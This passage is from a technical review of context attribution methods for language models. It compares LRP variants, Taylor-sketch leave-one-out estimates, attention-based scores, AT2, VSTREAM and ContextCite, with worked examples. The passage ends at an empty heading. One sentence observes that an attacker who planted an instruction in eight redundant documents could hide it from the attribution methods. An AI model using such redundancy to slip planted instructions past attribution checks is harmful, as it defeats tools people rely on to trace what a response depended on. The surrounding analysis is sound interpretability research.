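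The paper concludes that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results support only part of this conclusion. The correlation on IMDB reached 0.30 when CP-LRP's rule covered the first seven, eight or nine layers, but fell from 0.25 to 0.20 when that rule covered only the last two.

CP-LRP's better agreement with LOO does not carry over to the deletion curves. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on such measures, but in their own results this is true only for SST, where the gap is 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.83 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, CP-LRP has the larger gap. AttnLRP's lead on SST comes from removing the highest-ranked tokens first, which gave an area of 0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP did better when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed first, with 1.00 against 0.88.

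You et al. offer no reason for the difference on SST, but the exact LOO results suggest one. LOO has a smaller gap than both LRP methods on both datasets, so a closer match with LOO need not produce a larger gap. Film reviews often repeat their verdict, and LOO gives low scores to redundant words. LRP divides the output among all the words that contributed to it, so it can rank several of them highly even if each is redundant. AttnLRP also credits words for directing attention, which may help it find such groups, although the experiment does not test this.

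The IMDB curves also remove blocks of 16 tokens, whereas the correlations are for single tokens, so the two measures use different sources. Both experiments explain a classifier's choice of one label. A response of several hundred tokens would need the relevance of many predictions, each with its own final softmax.

### More derivatives at the full context

A different approach keeps the separate fades and improves the estimate at the point where they meet. Along the fade of one source, the Taylor expansion of the log-probability is

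$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}_i + T^{(2)}_{ii} + T^{(3)}_{iii} + \cdots$$

$T^{(r)}$ holds the derivatives of order $r$ at the full context, divided by $r!$. The first-order estimate uses only $T^{(1)}_i$. The LOO error also depends on the higher-order terms that involve only one source, such as $T^{(2)}_{11}$, but not on interactions between sources, such as $T^{(2)}_{12}$.

A short expansion is accurate for minor sources but not for one that dominates. In the single attention head, fading the token with a weight of 0.9 changes the output by $-0.09\,(w + 0.9w^2 + 0.81w^3 + \cdots)$. At $w = 1$ the first four terms give −0.31, but the true change is −0.9, and getting within 1% takes 44 terms. For the token with a weight of 0.1, two terms give 0.099, and the true change is 0.1.

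Computing the higher terms directly is infeasible for long contexts. With 1,000 sources, $T^{(3)}$ has a billion entries, although only 1,000 of them matter for LOO. Liaw and colleagues' algorithm estimates these entries from random projections, which they call sketches.

The second-order term is the simplest case. We draw a random number $g_j$ for each source, compute $\sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij} g_j$ for each source $i$, multiply the result by $g_i$, and average over many draws. The term containing $T^{(2)}_{ii}$ always has the positive factor $g_i^2$, while the interactions have factors such as $g_i g_j$, which are positive as often as negative and so cancel on average.

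Suppose two sources have $T^{(2)}_{11} = 1$, $T^{(2)}_{22} = 0$ and an interaction of 3, and each random number is 1 or −1. The draw (1, 1) gives estimates of 4 and 3, and the draw (1, −1) gives −2 and −3. Their averages are 1 and 0, the correct values.

Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers whose real and imaginary parts are each normally distributed, and multiply by the complex conjugate of $g_i$. Real numbers would fail from the third order on. The estimate of $T^{(3)}_{111}$ would also include $T^{(3)}_{122}$, because $g_1^2 g_2^2$ is never negative and so does not average to zero. With complex numbers, the corresponding factor does.

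Liaw and colleagues compute the projections without building the full arrays of derivatives. They apply forward differentiation to backpropagation, which computes the gradient, with one number for each source. They set the deletion weights to $zg$, where $z$ is a symbol, and carry every intermediate value as a short polynomial in $z$. For example, $(a + bz)(c + dz)$ becomes $ac + (ad + bc)z$ when they keep terms up to the first power. The final coefficients are the projections for every order up to the chosen limit $N$, so one run covers all sources and all these orders.

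Starting from the gradient also reduces noise. An earlier technique by Sam Gunn, designed to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, would project the log-probability instead. At second order, this compresses all of $T^{(2)}$ into one number per draw, so an interaction between the second and third sources adds noise to the estimate for the first. With the gradient, each source has its own projection, which contains only the interactions that involve that source.

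Some estimates will still be noisy. The algorithm discards the most extreme draws before averaging, and uses the same draws to estimate how uncertain each source's score is. It then deletes the sources with the most uncertain scores one at a time and measures their effects exactly.

### What the guarantee requires

The algorithm comes with a proof that its estimates are accurate if the log-probability is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Let $\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F$ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $T^{(r)}$. The function is stable, with bounds $\alpha(B)$, if for every $B > 0$ and every order $r$

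$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

The proof needs a finite $\alpha(4)$, so the bound on the terms must fall to a quarter with each order. Under this condition, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every estimate is within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ of the true value. For a fixed $\delta$, the number of runs is of the order of

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

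where $n$ is the number of sources. Beyond a certain length, a longer context needs no additional runs, although each run takes longer. Projecting the log-probability itself would require a number of runs that grows with $\log n$ and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They consider functions of the form $w^\top A w$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. Deleting source $i$ alone gives $A_{ii}$, so the LOO values are the diagonal of $A$. Querying such a function and its derivatives provides little more information than the product of $A$ with one or two vectors. For some matrices, no procedure can recover the diagonal accurately from fewer products than the formula above allows, up to a constant factor. The bound applies to methods that treat the model as a black box and use only its values and derivatives. It does not settle whether a method that exploits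 the internal structure of a transformer could need fewer.

The formula omits large constants. The proof sets the number of sketches to $256\,(N + \log(1/\delta))/(\varepsilon\sqrt{N})$ and the number of exact deletions to $16\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon$, with $N = \log_4(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 19,100 sketches and 360 deletions. With fewer than roughly 19,500 sources, the algorithm computes every LOO score exactly. Long contexts exceed that number when each token is a source, but hardly any do when the sources are sentences or documents. Each sketch also takes much more computation than a forward pass, because it includes backpropagation and uses polynomials with complex coefficients. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, so the algorithm may work with far fewer sketches, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

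The stability condition may be hard to satisfy. In the single attention head, the terms for a source with weight $p$ shrink by a factor of $p$ at each order. A finite $\alpha(4)$ requires a factor of 1/4 or less, so a source with more than a quarter of the head's attention violates the condition, unless its value equals the head's output. This calculation covers one head, and a whole model combines the outputs of many, but it suggests that the sources most likely to violate the condition are the ones a user most wants to find.

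### The test on twelve passages

The ceramic coating experiment avoids this difficulty. Liaw and colleagues kept the passage with the answer, which they had measured exactly, in the prompt while they sketched the rest, so the stability assumption has to hold only for the log-probability as a function of the 11 unrelated passages.

They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a fixed one-sentence response. Each of the 128 trials used eight sketches. For each passage and order, they dropped the highest and lowest values and averaged the other six. They computed terms up to the fourth order, and the estimated size of the terms decreased with each order. This is consistent with stability, but stability is a condition on every order, so four orders cannot establish it. With the same number of sketches, their estimates varied less between trials than those from Gunn's technique. For the four passages they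 plotted, the algorithm's uncertainty estimate stayed above the actual variation, and both grew as the passage faded.

The paper describes these experiments as "extremely minimal" and a proof of concept, and acknowledges that with 12 sources, deleting each one in turn may be faster. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method works on a real model, but not yet that it saves computation. They also don't show how well the expansion would do on a prompt with several influential passages, where holding one fixed would still leave the sketches to estimate the effects of the others.

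## Attention weights, averaged and learned

A model computes attention weights whenever it writes a response, so a method that uses only those weights needs no extra forward passes and no backpropagation. The standard baseline adds them up. Let $a_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to context token $j$ when the model generates response token $t$. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads in each layer and $|R|$ response tokens, the score of source $s_i$ is

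$$\text{attn}_i = \frac{1}{L H\,|R|}\sum_{\ell,\,h}\ \sum_{t \in R}\ \sum_{j \in s_i} a_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with a baseline that averages attention weights across heads. A score of 0.03 means that an average of 3% of each head's attention went to the source while the model wrote the response. The remaining 97% went to the other sources, the query and the earlier part of the response. Some papers sum over the heads instead of averaging, which leaves the ranking of sources unchanged.

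### What the weights leave out

In a single attention head, deleting a source lowers the output by $p\,(u - r)$, where $p$ is the source's total weight, $u$ is the weighted average of its values and $r$ is the output without the source. The attention score includes $p$ but not $u - r$.

Suppose that an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and that both tokens have the same value vector. The head outputs that vector whichever token is present, so deleting either one doesn't change the head's output, even though their attention scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

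This is more common than it may seem because the softmax redistributes a deleted token's weight among the remaining tokens. In the earlier single-head calculation, deleting one of two duplicates with weights of 0.45 each lowered the output by only 0.08. Duplicates therefore keep high attention scores while their LOO scores shrink. In the museum example, averaged attention would probably rank both news reports highly, even though their LOO scores are 0.

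Attention weights, like gradient norms, are never negative, so the outdated museum page could score as high as a page the model relied on.

Another problem is that information moves between positions. A head in layer 20 that gives a high weight to a full stop may be using a summary of the preceding sentence stored there. The query often comes after the context, so heads in early layers can copy facts from a source into the query's positions, where later heads can retrieve them. The averaged score then attributes these facts to the query and gives the source little credit.

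Heads also differ in what they do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Asked about a kicker's shortest field goal, the model wrote that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly these numbers in the match report, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 gave high weights to text that seemed unrelated. The weights in a head must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to attend to puts weight on some text, and the average counts it as much as the head in layer 19.

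Summing attention over a source's tokens favours long sources. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives 0.04 to a source with 40 tokens and 0.01 to a source with 10. Dividing by the number of tokens in the source removes this advantage but penalises a long paragraph in which a single number decided the answer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about attention weights well before anyone used them for context attribution. The main papers from 2019 studied classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Many of these classifiers had a single attention layer just before the final prediction, so its weights looked like a ranking of the words by importance.

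Jain and Wallace tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They compared the weights with gradients and LOO scores and found generally weak correlations. They also searched for other weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged, and often found very different ones. This can happen when two tokens have equal values, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because swapping their weights has no effect. Similar values are likely in a recurrent network, where each word's representation already contains information about its neighbours.

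In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and measured how the output changed. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' summary, the weights helped predict this change, but gradients predicted it better. Setting a weight to zero is a milder intervention than deleting a word, because neighbouring representations still contain information about the word. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well attention weights predict the leave-one-out error.

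In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a trained network computes its weights for every input with the same parameters. Weights that no trained network would produce reveal little about the ones a real network uses. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one acceptable explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

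Much of this dispute was about what should count as an explanation, which does not need to be settled to approximate LOO. The weak correlation between attention weights and LOO matters most here, and the objection to the alternative weights does not affect that result.

We can learn little about current language models from the exact correlations, because the older classifiers had one attention layer and chose one label, while a language model combines hundreds of heads over many layers and predicts a long series of tokens. But the criticism based on the arithmetic of attention does carry over, because a transformer head still mixes values and redistributes the weight of a missing token. You et al. (2020) also found that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones. In such a model the weights are the same for every text, so they cannot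 show which words mattered in a particular one.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), addressed the movement of information between positions. Their method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. If $A^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, with one row for each position,

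$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\,\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(0)} = I$$

Each row of $\tilde A^{(\ell)}$ attributes one position in layer $\ell$ to the original tokens. The matrix product sums over all paths through the layers, as CAGE does for sentences.

For example, a two-layer network might process three tokens: a date, a full stop and the current token. In the first layer, the full stop gives 0.8 of its attention to the date and 0.2 to itself, and the current token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the current token gives 0.9 to the full stop and 0.1 to itself. The current token never attends to the date directly, so averaged attention gives the date a score of 0. Rollout gives it 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while the full stop gets 0.18 and the current token 0.10.

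This version ignores the residual stream. You et al. state the formula in this form and criticise rollout for the omission, but Abnar and Zuidema roughly accounted for the residual stream by replacing each $A^{(\ell)}$ with $\tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$, as if half of every position's content came unchanged from the layer below. In the example, this lowers the date's score to 0.18 and raises the full stop's to 0.27. The ranking of the two tokens therefore depends on a mixing proportion that is assumed rather than measured.

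Rollout still leaves out the values and the feed-forward layers. It cannot give a negative score, and in a single layer with equal values it has the same error as the raw weights.

In a deep autoregressive model, rollout also pushes credit towards the start of the prompt, wherever the useful text is. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself and keeps any share that reaches it during the multiplication. In an idealised case where every later position gives the first token a tenth of its attention in every layer, rollout without the residual term assigns the first token about 97% of the total after 32 layers. With the residual term, it still assigns about 81%.

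BERT reads in both directions, so it does not have this problem, but rollout still did badly on it. In You et al.'s comparison with token-level LOO scores, rollout's average correlation was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB, far below CP-LRP's on both. Rollout was better at separating important from unimportant words in the deletion curves, with gaps of 0.35 and 1.47, but these are less than half the gaps for exact LOO.

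### One coefficient for each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took a different approach with AT2, short for Attribution with Attention. AT2 keeps the heads separate and learns from ablations how much each one should count. For each head, the weight on a source is

$$\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\sum_{j \in s_i} a_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}$$

and the source's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head:

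$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,\,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

AT2 gives the same ranking as averaged attention if all its coefficients are equal and positive. Suppose a model has two heads, one that copies dates and one that does nothing useful. The first head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.1 to two sources, and the second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.35 and 0.45, which puts the wrong source first. With coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0 for the second, the scores are 0.6 and 0.1, which corrects the ranking.

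To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran 32 random ablations on each. An ablation keeps or removes each source with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to the removed tokens in every layer and head. AT2 predicts the effect of an ablation as the LDS does, by adding up the scores of the sources that stay, and training adjusts the coefficients to raise the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities, after a transformation that stretches the probabilities over the whole number line:

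$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training starts from equal coefficients, which give the averaged baseline, and adjusts them only where the ablations support a change. It runs for 1,000 steps, each with 512 examples and one randomly chosen sentence from every response. The sources in training are single tokens, but the same coefficients can be used for sentences without further training, because AT2's scores are additive and a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

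The correlation is calculated within each example, so doubling all the scores for one response would leave its correlation the same. The training therefore doesn't tie the size of AT2's scores to a fall in log-probability, or make their size comparable between responses. The scores can rank the sources of one response, but they are a poor guide to whether the model used the context at all.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Exact LOO scores for 40 sources take 40 passes per response, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 1,600 responses of that size. The smallest version of ContextCite, which fits a new linear model to 32 ablations for each response, would reach the same total after about 2,000 responses. Someone with a single document to check would therefore need much more computation with AT2 than with either alternative, unless somebody else has already trained it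 for the same model.

Once trained, AT2 can score a new response without ablations. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention doesn't store the full table of attention weights, but AT2 can recompute the required weights from saved internal values. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, scoring a response this way was more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass.

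### How well the learned weights predict ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail for news summaries, and HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO for questions. For each sentence of a response, they measured the LDS and the top-5 drop, first with tokens as sources and then with sentences.

AT2 beat both averaged attention and the $\ell_1$ gradient norm throughout. It performed about as well as ContextCite with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. In the field goal example, AT2 and ContextCite with 256 ablations both gave high scores to tokens related to the claim, while averaged attention scored a token with no clear connection to the claim highest.

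The learned coefficients may explain why averaging can work in one model and fail in another. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so averaging over all layers dilutes the useful heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are spread more evenly. This explanation is plausible, but with only two models it is little more than a guess. Because the two models differ, a simple rule such as "use only the middle layers" would not suit every model.

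A second experiment covered models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The sources were parts of that reasoning, plus any context, and the target was the final response. The questions came from DROP, which tests reasoning about paragraphs, and from a collection of survey questions on global issues. With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 again beat the two low-compute baselines and roughly matched the linear models fitted to each response.

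AT2 was also useful for shortening prompts. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than keeping passages chosen by averaged attention or by ContextCite with 32 ablations. The experiment tests usefulness more than faithfulness, because a method that picked out relevant passages would do well even if the model had ignored them the first time.

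None of these results is a direct comparison with LOO. AT2 learns from ablations that remove about half of the sources together, and LDS measures how well it predicts ablations of the same kind. The coefficients therefore estimate a source's effect when many others are missing. In the museum example, removing one report changes the probability when the other is already gone, so training tends to give both reports positive scores, although their LOO scores are 0. A version of AT2 trained on single deletions might match LOO better, but deleting a single token changes the probability very little, so training would probably need many more runs to learn the same number of coefficients.

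### What one coefficient per head cannot capture

In the single-head formula, the effect of a deletion was $p\,(u - r)$, and AT2 in effect replaces the missing factor $u - r$ with a constant for each head. This works if a head's content matters about equally whenever the head attends strongly to something, as may be true of a head that copies names or numbers. It fails when the content's importance varies between sources within the same head. Two tokens with equal values and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in a single head still get scores in a nine-to-one ratio, whatever the coefficient.

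AT2 also uses only the weights from the response to the sources. In the example with the date and the full stop, the current token has a weight of 0 on the date in both layers, so the date scores 0 for any choice of coefficients. The training ablations block a source in every layer, so they do measure influence that passes through other positions, but the features don't represent that influence directly. A rollout score for each path might represent it, but would require many more coefficients.

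Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two more limits. AT2 does not represent interactions between tokens, so it cannot distinguish two redundant sources from two that the model needs together. Attention also helps form the whole probability distribution over the next token, not just the probability of the token the model picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both. When the response contains "cat", AT2 may still give a high score to the passage about the dog, which LOO would probably score below zero.

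It is only partly known how well the coefficients carry over to new kinds of text. AT2 did about as well when trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions with contexts, as when trained on examples of the task itself. This is good evidence that it doesn't need separate training for each dataset. But the Dolly prompts had at most 10,000 characters and the Natural Questions contexts at most 20,000, far shorter than the book-length inputs that some models now accept. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. Each model needs its own coefficients, and training them requires access to its attention weights, which companies rarely provide for their most capable systems.

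### Image regions in reasoning models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to images. It studies models that receive an image and a question and write a long chain of reasoning before answering. These models convert the image into vision tokens, which attention heads process much like text tokens. A single vision token often covers a meaningless patch, so the paper's method, VSTREAM, uses a separate vision model, DINOv3, to group the tokens into regions such as an object or a block of text. An image usually has 16 to 128 regions.

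For each reasoning step, VSTREAM averages every head's attention over the tokens in a region and multiplies the results by learned coefficients. Averaging rather than summing removes the advantage of large regions. The training closely follows AT2, using 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, and takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU. VSTREAM scores each step while the model is writing the next one, so a user can watch which parts of the image the reasoning depends on.

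The table compares VSTREAM with other methods. The values are averages over four models and five kinds of task, including geometry problems and scanned documents.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Time per response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.13 | – |
| Averaged attention | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2 ms |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.5 ms |
| Gradient norm | 0.63 | 0.79 | 280 ms |
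| AttnLRP | 0.70 | 0.88 | 260 ms |
| TAM | 0.68 | 0.97 | 190 ms |
| VSTREAM | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2 ms |
| Removing regions and measuring the effect | 0.72 | 1.02 | 150 ms |

Rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, did no better here than plain averaging. TAM, which Kang and colleagues describe as multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, did much better than both. This is consistent with the idea that ignoring the values is a serious fault of raw attention, but TAM also gives more weight to later layers, which may explain part of the improvement. VSTREAM matched TAM without using the values, by learning one coefficient per head.

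In these tests, measured removal was faster than the gradient methods and scored slightly higher than VSTREAM. VSTREAM was about 71 times as fast as measured removal.

The LDS column probably measures rank correlation over random sets of regions, although Kang and colleagues describe it as a rank correlation across regions, which suggests single deletions. With single deletions, random scores would average about 0 and measured removal would score close to 1, but the column gives 0.30 and 0.72. Over random sets, random scores that are all positive would still correlate with the response's likelihood, because both their sum and, usually, the likelihood rise when more regions remain. The 0.30 is therefore a baseline, and these values are not comparable with LDS values from other papers.

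Kang and colleagues came closer to a test against LOO with Qwen3-VL, one of the four models. They plotted the predicted effect of each region against the measured fall in log-probability and found an $R^2$ of 0.65, or a correlation of about 0.81. This is the most direct sign that coefficients learned from random subsets can also predict single removals. However, a few regions with large effects may account for much of this correlation, and image regions may repeat less information than retrieved documents do. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network raised $R^2$ only to 0.67, so the remaining error probably comes from information that the attention weights do not contain.

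VSTREAM transferred between tasks less well than AT2's results might suggest. When Kang and colleagues trained it on one kind of task and tested it on another, it kept roughly 75% to 90% of its LDS. These percentages understate the loss, because even random scores get an LDS above zero. On mathematics problems, coefficients learned from documents got an LDS of 0.53, compared with 0.72 for coefficients learned from mathematics and 0.31 for random scores, so almost half of the improvement over chance disappeared. The top-5 drop fell by up to 42%. Even so, every transferred version beat averaged attention, and training on a mixture of tasks restored full performance. A version trained without medical images got an LDS of 0.67 on radiology questions, against 0.41 for averaged attention. A wide range of training examples seems to matter more than an exact match with the task.

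Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on examples that the models answered correctly. Its $R^2$ for individual steps stays stable in correct chains of reasoning but declines in incorrect ones after about 20% of the chain. Its scores are therefore less reliable for finding the cause of a mistake than for checking a correct answer.

This also complicates one of the paper's findings. Kang and colleagues treated the region scores at each reasoning step as a point in space and traced the path between steps. In Qwen3-VL, the path was about twice as long in failed chains as in successful ones, and it wandered more. They interpret this as the model switching between hypotheses about the image. But the path consists of VSTREAM's predictions, which would also jump around more between steps if their errors were larger. Measuring the true effect of removing each region in a sample of failed chains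 would separate the two explanations.

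## Random ablations and linear surrogate models

AT2 uses the same coefficients for every response because fitting a new surrogate model each time can take too much computation, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. ContextCite, the method AT2 builds on, fits a new surrogate model for each response. It needs no prior training or access to the language model's internals, only the probability of the response under each altered context.

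### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first draw random ablations, which keep each source with probability one half, as in AT2's training. The vector $v$ records which sources stay, as in the LDS. The language model then scores the original response under each shortened context.

The next step converts each probability to a logit, again as in AT2, because a linear formula can produce numbers outside the range from 0 to 1. If $g(v)$ is the logit for ablation $v$, ContextCite then looks for weights $w_1, \ldots, w_d$ and a constant $b$ that predict the logits of all $n$ ablations:

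$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_j) - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weights are the attribution scores. A weight of 3 means that including the source multiplies the odds of the response by about 20.

The first term is ordinary least squares, and the second is the penalty that defines LASSO, a standard form of regression. Every non-zero weight adds to the penalty, so LASSO sets most weights to exactly zero and keeps the few that improve the predictions most. The penalty is necessary whenever there are more sources than ablations, because many different sets of weights then fit the data equally well. In the example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations for 98 sentences, and infinitely many sets of 98 weights can reproduce 32 numbers perfectly. The weights from LASSO also predicted the logits of other random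 ablations well. The measured logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two main sentences being present or absent.

A result from statistics explains why so few ablations can be enough. If only $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number needed is of the order of $k \log d$. A context with 980 sentences would need only about 50% more ablations than one with 98, if the response depended on the same number of sentences in each. Liaw and colleagues object that surrogate models have no formal accuracy guarantees for current language models and can fail when sources interact. The statistical result does not resolve this objection, because it assumes that the true relationship is linear.

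How much less computation ContextCite needs than exact LOO depends on the length of the context. CNN DailyMail articles average 32 sentences, so 32 ablations take as many forward passes as deleting each sentence in turn, although each pass covers only about half the text. For the much longer articles in TyDi QA, ContextCite needs about a fifth as many passes as exact LOO. Both methods can reuse the same passes for every statement in the response.

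### How many sources matter

ContextCite's efficiency depends on sparsity, meaning that few sources matter to any one statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail and Natural Questions, with responses from Llama-3-8B. They deleted each source individually and counted it as relevant to a sentence of the response if the deletion changed that sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually, few sources were relevant, even in contexts with many sources.

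This count uses single deletions, so it misses redundant sources. In the museum example, it would include only the leaflet, although the two news reports affect the log-probability in half of all random ablations. A context can therefore look sparser in this test than it is for the surrogate model.

In a second test, which avoids the problem, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted surrogates with LASSO and with ordinary least squares, then measured their errors on ablations not used for fitting. When fitted to few ablations, the LASSO surrogates were more accurate on both datasets. This is good evidence that a sparse linear formula describes typical responses to sentence-level ablations.

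The case for linear surrogate models is weaker for single words. On DROP, whose questions require reasoning about a paragraph, word-level scores had a lower LDS than sentence-level scores on other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

### LIME and Kernel SHAP

ContextCite's design is similar to that of LIME, which sets random features of a classifier's input to zero, records the output and fits a linear model with LASSO. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, so its linear model only has to be accurate near the original. ContextCite weights all ablations equally and aims for a model that is accurate across all possible ablations.

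Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression to estimate Shapley values. For an ablation that keeps $|v|$ of the $d$ sources, its weight is

$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

With 40 sources, the 40 ablations that remove a single source together get about ten times as much weight as all the ablations that remove 20. Uniform sampling would almost never produce an ablation that removes only one source.

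When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings, removing the top sources under ContextCite's uniform weights lowered the probability of the response more, especially when there were few ablations. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, likewise report that SHAP can predict random ablations worse than a constant would, while LASSO does much better. These results partly reflect how the tests work, because LASSO learns to predict uniform random ablations, whereas Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one.

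Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of altered inputs as part of the definition of an attribution method. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can disagree this much without either making an error, because they estimate different quantities.

### What the weights estimate

To find out what ContextCite estimates, suppose that there is no penalty and that the regression includes every possible ablation. Each source is then present in half of the ablations, independently of the others, so least squares determines each weight separately:

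$$w_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(g, v_i)}{\text{Var}(v_i)} = \mathbb{E}[g \mid v_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[g \mid v_i = 0]$$

The weight is the average output with the source minus the average output without it. Every ablation that contains source $i$ has a partner that differs only in lacking it, so the weight also equals the average effect of adding the source to each subset $S$ of the other sources:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\big]$$

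Here $N$ is the set of all sources. This average is the Banzhaf value, which originated as a measure of a voter's power to change an election's outcome.

LOO is the single term in which $S$ contains all the other sources. With 40 sources, that is one of about 550 billion terms, and all of them count equally in the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value averages the same differences with other weights:

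$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\big]$$

These weights give each subset size the same total, so the LOO term gets 1/40 of the weight. If a source has the same effect whatever else is in the context, all the differences are equal and the three scores agree.

The surrogate and LOO disagree in the museum example, in which two reports give the reopening date and a leaflet gives the museum's full name. Suppose the surrogate is fitted to log-probabilities. Each report adds 4 in the two subsets that lack the other report and nothing in the two that contain it, so its weight is the average, 2. The leaflet always adds 1.5, so its weight is 1.5. LOO gives each report 0 and the leaflet 1.5. The leaflet therefore ranks first under LOO but last under the surrogate, even if unlimited ablations remove all estimation error.

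The Shapley values are also 2, 2 and 1.5, but they differ from the surrogate's weights when three or more sources interact. If $m$ reports give the date, each has a Shapley value of $4/m$ and a Banzhaf value of $4/2^{m-1}$.

| Reports that give the date | LOO | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

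ContextCite handles a second copy better than LOO does, but its weights halve with each additional copy because a random ablation becomes less likely to remove all the others. An attacker who planted an instruction in eight documents could hide it from both methods. With three reports, the leaflet's 1.5 is again the highest score under every method in the table.

The Banzhaf and Shapley columns would stay the same if the model needed all $m$ reports together, but each report's LOO score would then be 4. Real weights are ambiguous in the same way. For the question about King Crimson, ContextCite's four highest scores with Llama-3-8B lay between 1.46 and 1.82. If no other sentences mattered, each of these four sentences would have an LOO score eight times its weight if the model needed all four together, but zero if any one of them was enough.

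### From random ablations to single deletions

The gap between ContextCite and LOO depends on how much text the ablations remove. If each ablation keeps each source with probability $q$, the weight of each of the two museum reports is $4(1-q)$. This is 2 at $q = 0.5$, the value ContextCite uses, and 0.4 at $q = 0.9$. The reports rank above the leaflet only if $q$ is below 0.625. As $q$ approaches 1, the weights approach the LOO scores.

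High values of $q$ make random sampling inefficient. If 40 sources each stay with probability 0.975, an ablation removes one source on average, and 32 ablations would miss about 45% of the sources. Deleting each source once is then better, and the best linear fit returns the LOO scores exactly, as follows from the infidelity formula. In this sense, LOO is a version of LIME with the smallest possible neighbourhood.

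### Penalties, noise and the logit scale

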